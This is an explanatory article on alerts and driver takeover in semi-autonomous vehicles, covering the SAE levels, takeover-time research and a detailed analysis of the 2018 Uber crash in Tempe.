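# Driver Alerts and the Handover Problem in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles

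## What is a handover, and what are the alerts for?

A semi-autonomous vehicle does much of the driving itself but needs a person to steer or brake when its software cannot manage, for example when a sensor fails, the lane markings disappear or a crashed lorry blocks the road. Engineers call this transfer of control a handover, or a takeover when they describe it from the driver's point of view. The handover problem is that the person must do the hardest part of the driving at short notice, often after a long stretch of doing very little. Manufacturers try to address this with alerts, such as a chime, a message on the dashboard or a vibration in the seat. "Supervisor" here means the person who receives the alerts, whether they own the car or are paid to sit in it.

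### What the supervisor has to do

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive wherever a person reasonably could). The levels classify features, so the same car may have a Level 2 feature for the motorway and a Level 4 feature for parking. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it intends to divide the work between software and person, so no test can measure it. A driver who has fallen asleep still has whatever job the level gives to drivers, but is failing to do it.

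Partial automation (Level 2) steers and controls speed continuously. The driver does everything else, which means watching the road, judging whether the car is coping, and stepping in at once if it is not. The driver cannot rely on alerts to know when to step in, because a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events and will give no alert for some hazards. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), PAVE's handout for the public, tells drivers that they are driving whenever such a feature is on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

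Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro is a current example. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that it changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights from the start of a trip to the destination, and that an early-access programme opens in some Californian cities in December 2026. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, calls it impressive for a "Level 2++" system. SAE International is right to reject such labels. The levels exist to establish who has to watch the road, and a driver using a "Level 2++" system has to watch it as much as one using a Level 2 system.

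Conditional automation, Level 3, performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, but only under set conditions such as slow motorway traffic in fair weather. The person in the driver's seat may look away, but must be able to drive and be "receptive", so that an alert will reliably get their attention. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice without having watched it. The person must also react to obvious mechanical failures that trigger no alert. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, that pull may be their only cue.

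As of late 2026, Mercedes has retreated from Level 3, while Volkswagen and General Motors are working towards it. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, the best-known example, won German approval at the end of 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023. Drivers could watch a film while it was on, but it worked only in congested motorway traffic at up to 64 km/h, by day, in good weather and on mapped roads. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and then out of the revised EQS because customers seldom used it, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news item. Its replacement is the Level 2 system described above, which requires drivers to watch the road. Volkswagen has begun testing Level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei, China, and wants the technology ready in 2027, but its permit does not allow it to sell them, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets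 L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, as Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

Paid test operators are a separate case, which the SAE levels describe badly. A finished Level 4 vehicle needs no supervisor within its operating area, because it can bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. A prototype may need a test driver who watches it and intervenes, but SAE International still classes it as Level 4, because the level is based on what the designers intend for the finished product. The operator therefore does work close to that of a Level 2 driver, in a vehicle whose label implies that nobody needs to watch. The label also does not mean that the operator will get an alert, because a vehicle that handles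 its own failures does not need to summon a driver. Mercedes and the Chinese company Momenta are currently testing Level 4 S-Class prototypes on public roads in Abu Dhabi, though 凤凰网 does not mention whether operators ride in them.

### Three kinds of alert

The alerts in these cars differ in what triggers them and in what the driver should do next, so whether "the warning worked" in a given crash depends first on which warning it was.

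| Alert | What triggers it | What the person should do | Time usually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | The automation is reaching a limit, such as a sensor fault or the end of its permitted road | Resume driving, or stop somewhere safe if the car cannot go on | At least several seconds at Level 3; experimenters often allow seven |
| Collision warning | The vehicle is about to hit something | Brake or steer immediately | Very little, often a few seconds or less |
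| Attention reminder | A camera or steering-wheel sensor suggests that the driver is not attending | Look at the road or put hands back on the wheel | No fixed deadline, as there may be no hazard |

A takeover request signals that the automation is reaching its limits, and it may sound when the road ahead is clear. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. The feature can handle a short stretch of faded lines using its digital map and the position of the car in front, but it issues a request if the lines stay hidden for longer. SAE calls this a "request to intervene" and reserves the term for Level 3. Researchers use "takeover request" more loosely, including in experiments on Level 2 systems.

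Collision warnings are older and simpler, and many cars with no automation have them. SAE International excludes them from its levels of driving automation because a warning does none of the driving and so does not change the driver's role. It also excludes automatic emergency braking, because it acts only for a moment. A driver using Level 2 automation must therefore watch the road just as closely whether or not the car has a collision warning.

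Unlike the other alerts, the attention reminder responds to something inside the cabin, so it carries no information about traffic. The chime is the same whether the road ahead is empty or has a stationary lorry on it. The reminder is useful because a driver who is already looking ahead can skip the first steps of a later takeover. SAE International treats this sort of monitoring as a countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance on the automation, and considers it useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. Some Level 2 cars also brake to a halt if the driver gives no sign of still supervising.

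### From the sound to the steering wheel

Suppose a driver is reading a message in a Level 3 car when a takeover request sounds. She has to hear it and realise it is meant for her. She looks up from the screen to the road. Then she has to understand the scene, including why the alert sounded, which lane she is in and what is beside and behind her. She chooses between braking and changing lanes. She then puts her hands on the wheel and her foot on the pedal before she steers or brakes.

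Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe much the same sequence in psychological terms, as perception, cognitive processing, choice of response, motor readiness and action. Experimenters can time several points in the sequence, such as when the driver's gaze first shifts, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver first intervenes. The steps overlap. Drivers can have their hands on the wheel while still looking for the problem, so an early "hands on" reading shows little about whether they have understood anything.

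Researchers use the last of those clock readings most often, and they call it takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) takes its definition from the international standard ISO 21959:2020, which measures the time "from the initiation of a takeover request until the start of manual driving". But researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count from the first visible sign that the driver is physically ready, such as hands returning to the wheel or a press of the button that switches to manual. Others count from the first conscious control of the vehicle, which they usually detect by a steering-wheel angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

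Liang and colleagues choose the second reading. They note that the time people need to get physically ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex, whereas the time to the first conscious input reflects how hard the situation is to understand. Their choice seems better for judging safety, since resting a hand on the wheel does not avoid a hazard, but it makes figures from different papers awkward to compare. For instance, Zhang and colleagues count a button press as an intervention, along with steering and braking, while Liang and colleagues count it only as readiness.

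Partial automation may give no alert, in which case timing of the driver's response has to start at the critical event, such as the car ahead braking. Zhang and colleagues include studies that start timing at either the alert or the event, but they leave out experiments in which the hazard and the alert came at different moments, because nobody can tell which one the driver reacted to. In one such experiment, the obstacle was in view three seconds before the alert, so a driver who was looking could have acted before the alert sounded.

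Takeover time, then, runs from the alert, or from the critical event if there is no alert, to the first deliberate steering or braking.

### When an alert can prevent a crash

Two degrees of steering barely moves a car. The first input only begins the manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre needs time of its own. An alert can prevent a crash only if

time budget ≥ takeover time + time the manoeuvre needs

where the time budget is the time from the alert to the collision, or to the point where the automation stops working. Researchers calculate it as if the car simply carried on in its lane at its present speed.

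A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 48 metres, a distance it would have covered in 1.7 seconds at its original speed. (In general this time is *v*/2*a*, for speed *v* and deceleration *a*.) Braking therefore takes up 1.7 seconds of the time budget, and the driver has the rest to respond. With a budget of seven seconds, a common choice in experiments, a driver who takes three seconds to respond stops about 63 metres short of the obstacle. A driver who takes six seconds has only one second of travel left and hits the obstacle at about 65 km/h. The alert has not prevented that crash, but it has made it much less violent than it would have been at 100 km/h. Both outcomes are realistic, since average takeover times in different experiments range from under one second to almost twenty.

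Designers therefore add a margin. Liang and colleagues express the time budget as a predicted takeover time plus a "takeover buffer", which has to allow for both the manoeuvre and errors in the prediction. Designers choose the buffer before the car is on the road, but no buffer can shorten the braking distance, which is set by physics.

The time a driver has to take over differs sharply between levels of automation. In one example from SAE International, a camera fault stops a Level 1 steering feature from finding the lane markings. The malfunction message appears just as the feature switches off, and the driver has to steer immediately. Level 2 drivers must also take over at once, so one who has looked away may have no usable time to respond. In the matching Level 3 example, a radar fails, and the car issues a takeover request, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds. Slowing delays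 the arrival at the obstacle and shortens the braking distance. However, the example gives no exact time, and SAE's classification imposes no requirements on anyone, so binding duties have to come from regulators.

This arithmetic applies only if the system detects the problem, or at least detects that it has reached its limits. A Level 2 feature that does not recognise an object as a hazard will drive towards it without alerting the driver, who will react only if she sees the danger herself. Late detection is a milder form of the same failure, because every second the software takes to identify an object comes off the driver's time budget.

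The person also has to believe the alert. Liang and colleagues cite research by Huang and Pitts on the risk of very early takeover requests, which drivers can mistake for false alarms and choose to ignore. A driver who hears the chime, looks up and sees an open road may go back to her phone while the time budget keeps running down.

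## What did the alert do in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. The software was driving, and a paid operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise it. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, which was too late to make any difference.

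The main source for these events is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 71 km/h | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
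| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, picked her up as an unknown object ("other") |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | The classification switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | The software reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | She became "other" again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
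| 1.2 | 70 km/h | She became a bicycle again, fully in the car's path. The software recognised an emergency and suppressed braking, with no alert |
| About 1 | 69 km/h | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The alert sounded, and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Vasquez began to steer left, which disengaged the software |
| 0.7 after impact | 60 km/h | Vasquez braked |

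The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It predicted each object's path from the object's recent track and a goal typical of its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever Herzberg's classification changed, the software discarded her earlier track, which showed her walking steadily across the road. It also did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk unless it had continually classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

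The car issued a takeover request in advance when it was about to leave the area Uber had mapped, and immediately if a sensor or the data recording failed. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took over and then switched the software back on. After that, the car was on a mapped route and its software registered no faults, so nothing triggered another request before the software recognised the emergency.

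Vasquez turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, far too soon for someone to hear a sound, look up, understand the scene and choose to steer. She had already been looking at the road for most of a second, so she was almost certainly reacting to the sight of Herzberg.

### Why the car waited

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began.

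Uber's reason was that it feared false alarms, which could make an unfinished system brake or swerve violently for no reason. Anyone who designs warnings faces this trade-off, but it justifies the delay in braking better than the silence, because an unnecessary chime does much less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop.

When the one-second delay ended, the software calculated whether it could still avoid the collision within its limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

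Under the rule, an emergency by definition already needed more braking than the software would apply. A second later, at Tempe speeds, the car was nearly 20 metres closer and needed even more. The software could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had moved away during that second or had been less serious than it first seemed. If a real hazard stayed in the road, the rule led to the late alert and the gentle slowdown. In Tempe, even the slowdown may not have happened. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier technical paper from the same investigation, could not establish whether it began before Vasquez steered.

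Accounts of the alert differ, partly because the investigators changed their own description. NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, from May 2018, stated that "the system is not designed to alert the operator", and Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) repeated the line. The final report shows that the system was designed to give an alert, but only after the one second in which it suppressed braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* incorrectly says the car alerted the driver while it was suppressing braking, which would have given Vasquez about 1.2 seconds of warning instead of 0.2. The final report states that no alert came at the start of that second.

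### Would an earlier alert have saved her?

If the car had sounded an alert 3.9 seconds before impact, the driver would have had almost exactly enough distance to stop, assuming a takeover time of 2.25 seconds, a figure from research on drivers' responses. The car had just come out of a long curve onto a straight stretch and was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, travelling at about 20 metres a second. It would have covered 45 metres before the driver braked, and braking at 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 29 metres more, for a total of 74 metres.

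The same sum for later alerts gives much worse results:

| Alert sounds | Distance to the point of impact | Distance covered before braking | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 s before impact | 74 m | 45 m | 29 m | The car stops with almost nothing to spare |
| 2.6 s before impact | About 50 m | 45 m | About 5 m | The car hits her at about 65 km/h instead of 72 |
| 1.2 s before impact | About 22 m | 43 m | None | The car hits her about a second before the driver brakes |

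The NTSB gives only the 74-metre distance, and the other two are estimates from the recorded speeds. The car was already slowing for a right turn, which is why it hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, but the calculations assume it held its speed until the driver braked. Even with the slowing included, an alert 2.6 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed by only six or seven km/h.

The result for an alert 3.9 seconds before impact depends heavily on the takeover time. When the software disengaged earlier in the trip, Vasquez took control three seconds after the alert. With the same delay after an alert at 3.9 seconds, the car would have hit Herzberg at just over 50 km/h. The braking rate matters less. The software's limit was seven metres per second squared, but Tempe police found that the car could brake at about nine on that road. Braking that hard would have stopped the car about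 seven metres short of Herzberg after an alert at 3.9 seconds, but would have helped very little after one at 2.6.

The calculations also treat Herzberg as standing still at the point of impact, but she was walking, so the car would have missed her if it had arrived slightly later. Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck* reports a police calculation that she needed another 2.1 feet (0.6 metres) to get clear, which is less than half a second's walk. If she had kept going, a driver alerted at 3.9 seconds could have taken about two and a half seconds to brake and still missed her. An alert at 2.6 seconds would still have been too late, because braking over the last five metres delays the car by only about a hundredth of a second.

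Uber's software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so it had no grounds for an earlier alert. At 3.9 seconds it classified Herzberg as a vehicle travelling in the next lane, and at 2.6 seconds as a stationary bicycle outside the car's path. Given what the software could perceive, removing the one-second delay before the alert would not have let the operator save her.

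Automatic braking 1.2 seconds before impact could have done more. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, if the brakes had reached full force at once. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and the car would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 56 km/h.

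Uber disabled the Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo regarded the factory systems as incompatible with Uber's, because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own systems would have done in 20 runs that varied how Herzberg walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

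Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Still, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The warning alone would have done little to help Herzberg, because a driver who took 2.25 seconds to respond would have had a quarter of a second left to brake.

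### The operator and her employer

An operator who was watching the road would not have needed an alert. The NTSB found that the street lighting was adequate and that nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. Because a driver in the curve would have been looking along her own lane, the NTSB counted only from 3.9 seconds before impact. It concluded that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. That estimate looks cautious, because the investigators seem to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact, and a car braking to a halt travels only half as far as it would at a constant speed in the same time. Calculating from distance instead gives the operator about 2.6 seconds.

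Tempe police came to the same conclusion from a shorter sighting distance. They calculated that an attentive driver could have reacted 143 feet (44 metres) away and stopped about 43 feet (13 metres) short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that the police ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive an ordinary one. The criticism is fair, because the calculation shows that the crash was avoidable in principle but gives little indication of how often a real supervisor would have avoided it.

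Vasquez fell far short of that standard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving software, but its records show she had not touched it since the disengagement 19 minutes earlier. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue, during her first lap of the route. She looked down 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

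The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020.

Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to log events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, after introducing the tablet to make logging easier, it gave both jobs to one person. The change let Uber run more cars, but it left nobody beside the operator to notice a hazard or see the operator using a phone. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, were using two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

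Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had a camera pointing at each operator, but it told investigators that it spot-checked the footage infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation. It still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining the rest. Having found so many violations with so few checks, Uber should have realized that it had a wider problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. The camera also didn't trigger reminders to pay attention, so she could look away for 26.5 seconds without hearing one.

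### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), with two people in each car. A new camera system chimed when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. If it had chimed three seconds into Vasquez's last look at her phone, she would have had about three seconds before impact, which is too little time by the calculations above. The system would have been more useful earlier in the shift, when a supervisor could have seen that she kept looking away and taken her off the road.

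Uber's larger technical changes were to what the car did on its own. Uber removed action suppression and let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent. It also quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. By the same rough arithmetic as before, full braking starting 1.2 seconds before the crash would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h under the new limit. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking could stay on. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of its changes before the crash.

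Uber then replayed the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that Uber had fixed this particular failure, but replaying a known crash is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. Uber also reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the one-second suppression of braking, but its cars were then travelling at up to 25 mph, and the limit on Mill Avenue was 45 mph.

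## How quickly do people take over after an alert?

People begin to steer or brake an average of 2.72 seconds after the alert, according to a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 129 experiments and 4,556 participants. Most experiments tested several conditions, so the 129 experiments produced 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

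The extremes come from very different tasks. In one experiment near the bottom of the range, participants took 0.87 seconds on average to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In the slowest experiment, the car gave a 60-second countdown, so participants had no reason to hurry and took over after 19.8 seconds.

Urgency explains much of the variation in takeover times. Zhang and colleagues rated a scenario as highly urgent if a collision was eight seconds away or less, or if the experimenter had told participants to react as fast as possible. The average takeover time in those scenarios was 2.25 seconds, which happens to match the figure in the NTSB's stopping calculation for Tempe. The average rose to 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 seconds at low urgency, where no collision was foreseeable or it was at least 15 seconds away.

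Drivers therefore often take over slowly by choice. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychologist Heikki Summala between drivers' ability to intervene quickly and their motivation to do so. Drivers who have time check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists a simulator experiment in which participants were reading a magazine on a road with no traffic when the request came. They looked back at the road within about 1.4 seconds but took between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

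### What makes people faster or slower

The best evidence on causes comes from experiments that compare two conditions and hold everything else constant. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time | Studies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
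| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
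| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |

The two largest effects, for sound and vibration, are among the least certain. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. In that model, drivers in an urgent scenario take over only about half a second sooner when the request is audible. That advantage is still worth having, because a driver looking at a phone can easily miss a dashboard light.

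The model also gives a smaller estimate of the delay from handheld devices, about 0.6 seconds in an urgent scenario. Both estimates show that handheld devices slow takeover, and the cause seems to be mostly physical. In separate work, Zhang's group found that moving the arms from the task to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices where a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen instead.

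In this model, each factor that slows the driver multiplies the average takeover time. The baseline is 2.15 seconds, for a driver in a Level 3 car who is looking at a mounted screen when an audible, urgent request comes, with no other traffic to consider. Holding the device multiplies that time by 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by 1.20, so the average with both is about 3.25 seconds.

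Six studies comparing takeover times for younger and older drivers, including one with average ages of 20 and 70, show no clear difference overall. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks. The results vary, however. Liang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants were reading before an unhurried takeover, and the younger group took 3.61 seconds on average, compared with 4.33 for the older group.

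Drivers given a longer time budget use only part of the extra time. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), at 60 km/h, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 2.98 with a seven-second one. Drivers used about 0.9 of the four extra seconds, and the time left for the manoeuvre grew from 0.9 seconds to 4.0. With budgets of 11 and 15 seconds, takeover times were 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, so nearly all the additional time was left for the manoeuvre.

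### Why the average misleads

An alert timed for the average driver comes too late for many others. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most people respond relatively quickly but some take much longer. Response times have a minimum of roughly half a second and no upper limit.

A 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulate, gives suitable numbers for an example. In one of its conditions, young drivers with no other task had to take over in moderate traffic with a time budget of seven seconds. Their mean takeover time was 3.32 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of the spread around the mean) of 1.44 seconds. Suppose that the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed quantities that cannot fall below zero. Its two parameters are then

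σ² = ln(1 + (1.44 / 3.32)²) ≈ 0.172, so σ ≈ 0.415

μ = ln(3.32) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.114

and the time that a given share of drivers exceed is e^(μ + zσ), where *z* is 1.645 for one driver in 20 and 2.326 for one in 100. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car covers 31.3 metres a second, which gives these distances:

| | Takeover time | Distance covered before the driver responds |
|---|---|---|
| Half of drivers need more than | 3.0 s | 95 m |
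| Mean | 3.3 s | 104 m |
| One driver in 20 needs more than | 6.0 s | 189 m |
| One driver in 100 needs more than | 8.0 s | 250 m |

The slowest 1% of drivers would travel at least 146 metres further than the average driver before touching the controls. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the threshold for the slowest 1% at only 6.7 seconds. That curve is a poor choice because it also implies that about 1% of drivers respond before the alert sounds.

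With the seven-second budget, about 2% of these drivers would not have responded by the time the car reached the obstacle. Braking from 70 mph at 8 metres per second squared requires the distance the car would cover in about two seconds at full speed, so a driver has to start braking within five seconds to stop in time. On the log-normal assumption, about one in nine would miss that deadline. Some of them could still steer around the obstacle, and others would hit it at reduced speed. These drivers would respond too late to stop even though the sample was young and undistracted, in an experiment, and its average of 3.3 seconds seems comfortable against a budget of seven.

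The tail is an estimate, and the true one could be thinner or fatter than log-normal. Experimenters can record a takeover time only if the driver responds before the simulated crash, so a study with a seven-second budget could not have recorded a time of eight seconds. A rough check suggests that the example does not exaggerate the tail. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% above the median. In the example it is only 9% above, so typical takeover times may be slightly more skewed than the example assumes.

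Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times vary more. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The standard deviation was 0.24 seconds in the stop-sign experiment and 9.3 seconds in the one with the countdown. If the spread in Körber's example grew in proportion to the mean, adding 1.33 seconds for a handheld device would raise the mean to 4.65 seconds and the one-in-20 time from 6.0 seconds to 8.4, an increase almost twice as large.

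The average takeover time in the meta-analysis is 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds across the 520 study means. That standard deviation reflects differences between experiments, such as a stop sign in one and a one-minute countdown in another. It does not directly measure how much drivers differ when they face the same situation. Estimating how many drivers would need more than a seven-second time budget requires the standard deviation from within a comparable experiment.

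Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, argued that researchers had come to design for the mean or median driver. They asked 26 people to drive a simulated automated car while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and to take over when prompted, with no hazard and no time pressure. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that the participants were aged 20 to 52 and the car was travelling at 70 mph. The fastest takeover took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7, by which time the car would have gone about 800 metres. Participants took longer to take over when they were reading, and their times varied more.

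The driver who took 25.7 seconds had no reason to rush, so that time does not show how long anyone would take in an emergency. It does matter for planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, which are likely to be much more common than emergencies. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) advises designers to look at the range of times as well as the average.

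### Should the time budget adapt to the driver?

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025, including six earlier reviews, to find how much time drivers need to take over. They found no agreed time for all situations, and the recommended times in the experiments they tabulate range from five to 15 seconds. Gold and colleagues (2013) noted that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation even with the usual seven seconds. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) judged seven seconds suitable at speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

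Reviews from before and after the meta-analysis support this. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues (2017) thought ten seconds adequate, though they noted that the driver's state and the circumstances affect how well people cope. Like Zhang and colleagues, Weaver and DeLucia (2022) reported that the time budget strongly influences how quickly and how well people take over.

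Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to use several sources of data to predict the takeover time for each handover, and to set the time budget to match. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals can register whether the driver is physically ready, and sensors that monitor the road can show how demanding the situation is. Researchers have widely validated both. Cabin cameras can detect whether the driver is looking at the road, which is a strong predictor of delay, but they work less well in poor lighting or when something blocks their view. Heart-rate monitors and other wearables are further from practical use because movement and electrical noise disturb their readings.

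The case against a single fixed time budget is strong. A driver holding a phone is likely to respond more slowly, and a car that can detect the phone should allow for that. It is less clear how much prediction can achieve. Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover time from the recommended budget in ten studies and found a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On those figures, even a perfect prediction of takeover time would determine less than a third of the budget, and the rest would be a margin that somebody had to choose in advance.

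Even the six-second average is uncertain. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer still, so the average partly reflects what the researchers chose to test. Li and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly by comparing buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate.

Sensors can also only partly predict which drivers will be unusually slow. Körber's young drivers all faced the same traffic and had no distracting task, but their takeover times still differed by several seconds on the log-normal estimate. A car could adjust for age, traffic and distraction, but it would have much more trouble identifying in advance the one driver in 100 who needs eight seconds. Adaptive time budgets look most useful for planned handovers, because the car can alert a slow driver well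 before its permitted road ends, but in an emergency it can't extend the time available.

### Trained test operators

The response times that companies report for operators in their test vehicles are much shorter than those in most experiments. California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report disengagements, when control passes from the software to the operator. The early reports also had to include how long the operator took to respond. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed this data for 2014 to 2017, which covered 1,143 takeovers at four companies. The companies' mean response times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds.

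The fastest reaction times come from Google and Mercedes-Benz. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, found a mean of 0.83 seconds for 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 seconds for 487 at Mercedes. They point out that these times are almost the same as the 0.82 seconds people took to brake in an earlier study of ordinary driving in test vehicles. In that earlier study, people took about 0.27 seconds longer in their own cars.

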